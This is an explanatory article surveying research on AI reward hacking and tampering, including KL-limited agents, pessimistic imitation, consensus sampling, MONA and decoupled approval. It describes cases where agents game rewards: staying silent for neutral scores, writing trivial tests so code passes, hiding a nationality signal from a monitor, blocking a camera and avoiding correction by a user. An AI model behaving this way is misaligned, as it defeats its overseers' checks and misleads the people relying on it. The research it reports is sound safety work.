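In the experiment, the agent under training wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's base policy. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward after each reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, or pieces of text.

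Cohen and colleagues first tried a KL penalty with a fixed strength. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they built a hard KL limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation into the agent's network.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Silent turns are short, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. With 10 nats, the agent could not make silence certain, but it used almost its whole allowance trying.

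As in the theorem, most of the agent's divergence from the base model came at the start. After a few empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. When the researchers retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total limit, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The average divergence per token had halved, which might have made the agent seem closer to a normal teacher. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

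Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Ten nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral, as in the coin example. They did not measure the training text, so this is a guess.

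The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people would not show, and that an agent can exploit this while staying close to the imitator. It does not test whether reward-maximising plans are simple, because silence would be just as simple if it earned no reward. The result might also arise just because Mixtral gives repetition too much probability. The agent could not interfere with the classifier, so this was reward hacking without tampering.

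### Penalties in recent training

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar failure in a coding task. Models first learned from human demonstrations, then trained on a reward they could hack, with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitation policy. At all three penalty strengths, including zero, the models hacked the reward more than 96% of the time. A different method, which adds a second network trained to tell the model's answers from human ones, reduced hacking to 1%.

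The paper's explanation is that a KL penalty adds up differences token by token, while the properties people care about belong to the whole answer. A hacked answer may keep its divergence low by reusing many familiar phrases and patterns. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues, a commenter had suggested a related remedy of checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole.

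The penalties in this experiment may have been too weak, since the strongest had a coefficient of only 0.01. The KL penalty that Zhao and colleagues tested did stop tampering, but it prevented most of the learning. The second network is also limited because it can flag only answers that don't resemble human ones.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. That is no longer true. Lambert reports that the training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 have no such penalty. Lambert and colleagues also dropped it when they trained an agent to use a computer terminal, because a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Reinforcement learning without a penalty still tends to find solutions fairly close to the starting model, but nothing stops it from moving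 further away if a more distant solution earns a higher reward.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose.

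The table shows three invented models of how the cleaners might react to their first fire alarm. Model C is the variant that maximises reward from this moment on.

| | Weight | Leave the building | Keep cleaning | Tape the lens | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 49% | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model C | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (weighted average) | – | 79.3% | 19.7% | 1% | – |
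| Pessimistic imitator (lowest value) | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An agent whose base policy is the ordinary imitator could make taping certain with a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from that policy. The pessimistic imitator gives taping a probability of zero, so no finite KL limit allows it. This imitator has to ask for help because no action is possible under both model C and the other models. If a cleaner then leaves the building, that answer rules out model C. At the next alarm, the imitator has a 70% chance of leaving, a 10% chance of continuing to clean, and a 20% chance of asking for help.

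The imitator uses a number α to decide which models count as plausible. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models, which makes it more cautious.

The guarantee, Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper, says that any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the people themselves. It holds as long as the true model of the people is among the plausible ones. Write μ(a) for the probability that the people take action a, ν(a) for the pessimistic imitator's probability, and π(a) for the agent's. The proof takes three steps:

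1. The imitator takes the minimum over a set of models that includes μ, so ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action.
2. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so ln(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ ln(π(a)/μ(a)).
3. Averaging both sides over the agent's actions gives KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ). If the left side is at most b, so is the right.

The coin example therefore cannot arise. An agent within a finite limit never does anything that the people never do. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

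The repair makes a KL limit as good as one based on people's actual behaviour, but no better. If real cleaners tape the lens once in a million shifts, an agent with a limit of 10 nats could still raise that rate to about 76%. The repair only contains the agent, which still gains as much from a taped lens as before. For acts that people never commit, though, this containment is as strict as possible.

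The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the 2021 method, presents the method as protection against a related danger. A learned model of a person might contain an optimiser with its own aims that predicts well until it has a chance to act. Such a model can influence an ordinary imitator's predictions, but under the pessimistic rule it can only lower the probability of an action and trigger a question.

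### How often it has to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the pessimistic imitator on a fictional travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants the answers in certain proportions, and quits on strong evidence that the proportions are wrong.

The imitator started with about 530,000 possible models of the employee and an α of 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients make requests on three steps in eight, so it asked for help on about 4% of the steps with a request. In one example, the true probability of a recommendation was 22%. The plausible models' estimates ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

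The theoretical limit on asking is far weaker. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if one cubes the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum over all time is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where w is the weight that the true model has at the start. The sum is finite, so asking must become rare eventually. But for the travel agency, with equal starting weights, the limit is about 2 × 10^50, which says nothing useful about a run of 32,768 steps.

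The same paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the plausible ones. For the travel agency, the chance of losing it is at most about one in 190 million. Designers of a real system would have to estimate w before choosing α, and the paper has no general method for this. The paper also assumes that one of the models matches the person exactly. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic in many settings and hope that a close match would be enough, but they have not proved it.

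A more recent result relies on similarity between situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make irreversible mistakes and asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even if it never sees exactly the same situation twice.

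This can take a very long time if situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe a situation, the total shortfall in reward can grow with time T roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall would take about four million times as long. The agent in this proof learns to do as well as its mentor and does not try to maximise a flawed reward, so the result supports asking for help but does not show how that would work under a KL limit.

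### Approximating it with a few models

Nobody can run the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model, because it would have to track an enormous number of possible programs. The 2024 paper therefore includes no experiment with it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small group of models might stand in for the full set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

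Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a practical method with a similar rule. The designers have k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer) / (average of all k probabilities).

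If the method rejects an answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. Suppose one of three models assigns an answer a probability of 90% and the other two assign it 0.1% each. With s = 2, the method accepts that answer about 0.3% of the time. With s = 1, it uses the lowest probability alone, as the pessimistic imitator does.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever counts as harmful. They tested the method, consensus sampling, on three image generators, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a generator at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts. It declined to answer 37% of the prompts when R was 1, and none when R was 4. They describe the test as a sanity check, and it was easy because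 the unsafe generator gave its own picture a probability of 100%, which made it stand out.

The main obstacle is that even harmless language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text. The method would almost always decline to give a long answer, so it suits short answers, such as yes or no, better than essays or long plans. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes refining the method by tracking failed attempts and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task.

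Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share a flaw. If several models were trained on similar text, even the lowest probability that any of them assigns to a silent teacher staying silent might be high. Kalai and colleagues did not train an agent to maximise reward against their method, so it is unknown how well the method would resist such an agent.

### A ceiling on capability

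Even a perfect version would limit the agent's performance. Cohen and colleagues say their approach offers a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to the best possible performance, because any constraint that forbids radically inhuman behaviour also forbids radically inhuman solutions.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replies that if the agent can infer from past rewards what would be rewarded in a new situation, it can probably infer from past behaviour what would be normal there. But reward may generalise further than behaviour. A person could sensibly reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if it took some steps the person would never have taken.

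*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, suggests a way to raise the limit on performance. Its agent is the pessimistic planner that could go for years without testing the camera hypothesis. Because it plans for itself instead of imitating, it can use any pattern it is sure enough about, including those its mentor has missed. Cohen and Hutter think people very often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, so they expect such an agent to outperform people. They proved this only for a toy case and otherwise argue informally.

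## Changing the objective so that tampering does not pay

Under pessimistic imitation, as under the other softening methods, taping the lens still earns as much reward as before. Designers can instead change the agent's objective so that interfering with the scoring process no longer increases its value. They might have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, learn the value of a situation from somewhere else, or plan over a shorter period.

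### Judging the future by today's reward function

Suppose the office-cleaning robot can rewrite its scoring program so that it always returns 1. An ordinary agent predicts that it will receive 1 after the rewrite and prefers that to the 0.8 it gets for honest cleaning. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the robot instead predicts the state of the office and scores that prediction with its current program. After the rewrite it would have no reason to clean, and the current program might give a dirty office 0.1, so the rewrite would score worse than honest cleaning.

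Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can change any part of their own code. They analyse it in a small grid world called rocks and diamonds. The agent can push objects into a goal area, where the designers want diamonds but no rocks. One switch sets the reward for each diamond to +1 or −1, and another does the same for each rock. The agent flips a switch by stepping on it. Both switches start out wrong, so rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. If the agent passes a user on its route, the user corrects both switches, but the agent can walk around the user.

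A causal diagram of this world has an arrow wherever one thing can influence another. Two of its paths lead from the agent's first action to its next reward:

- action → positions of the objects → reward
- action → switches → reward

An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from its actions to its reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward by doing the task, but it may also be able to earn reward by changing the future settings of its reward function, which gives it a possible reason to tamper. Current-reward-function optimisation removes this second path by scoring every future step with the present settings.

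This does not settle what the agent will do, because its later actions will depend on how the switches are set at that time. One version of the agent takes this into account and scores each possible future by the current settings. Suppose the map has one diamond and two rocks. If the agent leaves the switches alone and gathers both rocks, it scores 2 points per step. If it flips the diamond switch, it will later gather the diamond too, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. If it lets the user correct the switches, it will later gather only the diamond, for a score of −1. It therefore leaves the switches alone and avoids the user.

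Another version of the agent plans as if it will keep following its current reward function whatever happens to the switches. It expects to gather rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. It takes the direct route, the user corrects the switches, and the agent then gathers the diamond.

| Agent | Behaviour | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
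|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both switches to +1, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Preserves its reward function | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores future changes | Passes the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the agent that protects its reward function scores lower on the true reward than the one that rewrites it. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, because the designers assumed the user could correct the switches. The version that ignores future changes removes the incentive to tamper more fully, but it also will not protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, may account for them.

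The result for the agent that ignores changes depends on two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score the state of the world, not its own future settings. The first assumption could fail if people or other machines can read the agent's code. The agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The robot can still learn exactly how its scoring program works, but the change removes its incentive to rewrite the program. The present reward function may still be wrong, and the robot would exploit its errors, though a quantiliser or a KL penalty could limit that exploitation. The design also requires an agent that can run its reward function on imagined futures, and a language model trained in the usual way does not choose its words like that.

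### False inputs and manipulated feedback

The robot's current scoring program may count messes in camera images. If the robot imagines covering the lens with a photograph of a clean floor, the program will give that predicted image full marks. The robot can therefore score well by falsifying the program's input, without changing the program.

Everitt and colleagues model this with a second version of rocks and diamonds, in which the agent sees only four tiles at a time. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to part of the lens, by visiting a certain tile. An ordinary agent fills its view with four fakes and then goes to the goal area.

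One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on its latest camera image. A robot that plans to cover its lens with a photograph believes the mess will still be there, so a reward function that reads this belief correctly gives the plan a low score. This remedy requires the robot to understand its camera, whereas hiding the source of its reward would try to prevent that understanding.

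The difficulty is reading the agent's beliefs. Suppose a network stores 90% confidence that the office is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent might also find beliefs that the reward function decodes incorrectly. Finally, the network will represent whether the office is clean only if the robot's observations sometimes reveal it.

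When people train or correct an agent's reward function, the agent can manipulate their feedback. For instance, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update. AI safety researchers sometimes divide wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. In the easy problem, the designers already have a reward function they trust and only need the agent to judge its plans by that function instead of raising the function's output. In the hard problem, nobody can write the function down, so the agent must learn what people want without gaining a reason to make them easier to please.

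Falsified inputs do not belong clearly on either side. An agent with a good model of the world can distinguish a photograph from a floor, so that case is easy. But no model is perfect, and designers cannot list every way an agent might deceive itself.

For the hard problem, Everitt and colleagues discuss two designs that give the agent no reason to steer its own conclusions. In the first, the agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed reward function that it cannot observe. It gains nothing by forging feedback, because forged feedback would give no evidence of what people want. But the designers must specify how feedback relates to people's wishes, and if they get this wrong, the agent may misread honest feedback or trust corrupted feedback.

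In the second design, the agent works out what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In rocks and diamonds, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent infers that the user would then have set the switches to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds however the switches are now set. But it may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy.

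Both designs remove the agent's reason to steer feedback towards an easier goal, but the agent still has a reason to seek more information. It might forcibly interrogate its user to find out what they want. Softening the optimisation could help here, because a base policy drawn from human assistants would almost never include this.

### Learning the value of a state from elsewhere

The house robot whose sensor short-circuited in the shower could not check the false reward from anywhere else. In their 2017 work on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the robot also receive information about the reward in states other than its current one. For example, it could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

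Their smallest example has two states, such as a hall and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The robot knows that at most one of the states corrupts the reports it receives there.

| Feedback | Report received in the hall | Report received in the kitchen | Possible true rewards (hall, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hall 0 | Kitchen 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | (0, 1) |

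With ordinary feedback, either report could be false, and the robot knows only that they are not both false. With decoupled feedback, it receives the same pair of reports in both rooms. These reports must be true, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt, which the robot knows is impossible.

Had the rooms disagreed, the robot could not have told which to believe. Theorem 19 of the paper gives a general condition for avoiding this. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from

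- at least one state that the designers have made safe, or
- more than 2q states.

In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. At most q of the 2q + 1 reports can be false, so at least q + 1 give the true value.

In a world of 10,000 states, ten of them corrupt, 21 observation points per state would be enough for an agent designed to maximise the true reward to reduce its average regret to zero in the long run. The quantiliser in the same paper needed no extra reports, but in such a world it could guarantee only a regret of at most about 0.06.

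The theorem also assumes that the agent can travel between any two states, and its proof uses an agent that explores at random. For a world with ten states and four actions, in which no journey needs more than five steps on average, the theorem's upper bound on the learning time is about 21 billion steps. As with the quantiliser, the agent might gain lasting control of its reward while exploring.

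Whether a real source of feedback meets the condition depends on where the agent can receive it. People can evaluate any situation while the agent is back in a secure laboratory. Stories about human life can describe almost any situation and reach the agent in many places. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which the agent always misperceives a person's action in one state. The agent concludes that the person prefers that state, and nothing it sees elsewhere can correct the mistake.

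The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent receives a report. If people make the same mistake about a situation wherever the agent asks them, every report will be wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues suggest that other methods, including quantilisation, can still help with such errors. They also suggest quantilisation when designers cannot supply such rich feedback.

Decoupling improves the agent's inference about its reward but does not by itself change the agent's objective. An agent that seeks the true reward can now learn to leave the shower, but one that seeks favourable reports might still look for a place where, as Everitt and colleagues put it, it hears only stories about its "own greatness".

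### Planning one step at a time

Taping a lens costs effort now and brings reward later. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to make that investment, but it also has no reason to start any useful task that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the useful plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, an overseer estimates how much the agent's action will help later, and the agent receives that estimate as part of its immediate reward:

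- ordinary training maximises reward now + all later rewards
- MONA maximises reward now + the overseer's approval now.

The overseer must judge the action without seeing what it leads to, so a plan gets no extra approval for earning high reward in ways the overseer does not understand. With ordinary feedback on each step, training can still reward an early action for its later results.

Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as before to show that a MONA agent can have an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but none to control later situations or rewards. It may know how to arrange an undetectable trick for tomorrow, but it does not consider tomorrow's reward when choosing today's action. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now.

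MONA therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each necessary but not sufficient alone. The agent still benefits from a single action that earns undeserved reward, such as telling users what they want to hear in one reply.

### The camera test

One of the tests, Camera Dropbox, closely resembles the robot with the taped lens. An agent on a four-by-four grid with two boxes is meant to push one of them into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

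Suppose the honest route takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15. The honest route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points and the trick earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that plans the whole game blocks the camera. For an agent that plans one step at a time, the move that blocks the camera earns only −0.01 points. It also earns less approval than a move towards the hole, because approval measures how well an agent could do from the new position if it did the task properly.

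Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with neural networks:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA achieved this only because its agents never discovered the trick. They started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and under MONA it unlearned the trick in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. The persona-preserving penalty that Zhao and colleagues tested may have worked mainly by making a hack less likely to come up in training, but this result shows that MONA also removes the reward for a hack the agent already knows.

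The researchers computed the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so it was ideal. When they added random errors to it, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed, but it started hacking again if it planned too far ahead. With moderate errors, the agent still did the task and left the camera alone over a range of planning horizons.

Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned to do very little.

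### Language models that shape their own evaluation

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. An automated judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that MONA did not let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote its tests.

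In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from its summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had set the "correct" decisions to match the applicant's nationality in every case but the applicant's finances in only 70% of cases. The model earned 1 point for a "correct" decision and −1 for any other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

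The ordinary model beat the best score possible without using nationality, and it did so without alerting the monitor. It described otherwise identical applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

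### How approval can bring long-term aims back

An overseer who bases approval on results can undo this protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each summary and used the outcome as the approval. The model again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the frozen copy picked up the hints. Each update still rewarded only one step, but the approval for that step now included the gain from the whole hack.

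Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. The main experiments used a less restrictive way, which is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. At the other extreme, overseers wait for the real outcome and reward the action based on it, which recreates ordinary training.

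Prediction markets are an intermediate case. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

Even approval that does not depend on outcomes can fail if the agent tampers with it in the same step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by combining short-sighted training with decoupled feedback. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a person to rate the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

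Suppose a person gives cleaning 1 point and pressing a button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 points to whatever rating the agent then receives. If the person rates the action the agent has just taken, cleaning gets a rating of 1 and pressing gets 10, so the agent learns to press. Now suppose the agent draws the action it asks the person to rate independently of the action it takes, and presses the button with probability p. The average rating is then 1 + 10p when it asks about cleaning and 10p when it asks about pressing. Cleaning's average is 1 point higher whatever the value of p, so training favours cleaning even if the person knows nothing about the button.

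Decoupled approval protects against tampering only if the tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. It would fail, for example, if the agent persuaded the person that pressing the button was wonderful, because only the rating for pressing would rise. Under this assumption of equal shifts, Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as without tampering. In REALab, a simulated world where agents can move the blocks that store their reward, ordinary agents tampered, while those with decoupled approval avoided it and still did the task well.

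### What short horizons leave to softening

MONA removes the incentive that training creates for multi-step tampering, but a model may still have a motive to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model's character may lead it to pursue reward hacks for other reasons, and they cite Richard Ngo's worry that a model trained on short horizons may still learn to plan over long ones. An agent can also complete the first half of a hack by accident and then find that the second half brings immediate reward. A model that already seeks reward across a whole conversation, as o3 sometimes seemed to, might keep doing so at first.

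The method also limits what an agent can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well the expert could continue. But the agent would struggle to find anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that looked like a mistake to top players. In early 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems that existed then and recommended better monitoring first.

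They are sceptical of softening the optimisation instead, partly because developers cannot easily choose how strong a penalty should be if they cannot detect the hacking it should prevent.

The two approaches can still complement each other. Quantilising each step separately gives weak protection against dangerous sequences of steps. But if the quantiliser ranks steps by an overseer's approval instead of long-term reward, a step does not rank higher just because it sets up a later hack.

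A KL penalty also limits tampering more effectively when the horizon is short. In the earlier example, the gain from taping the lens eventually exceeded the penalty because the robot incurred the penalty once and gained 0.2 points in every shift from then on. If only the current shift counts, and the overseer approves of both actions equally, the total gain is 0.2 points. With a penalty of 1 point per nat, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of taping, relative to honest cleaning, by e^0.2, or about 1.2. This raises the rate of taping from one in a million to about 1.2 in a million.
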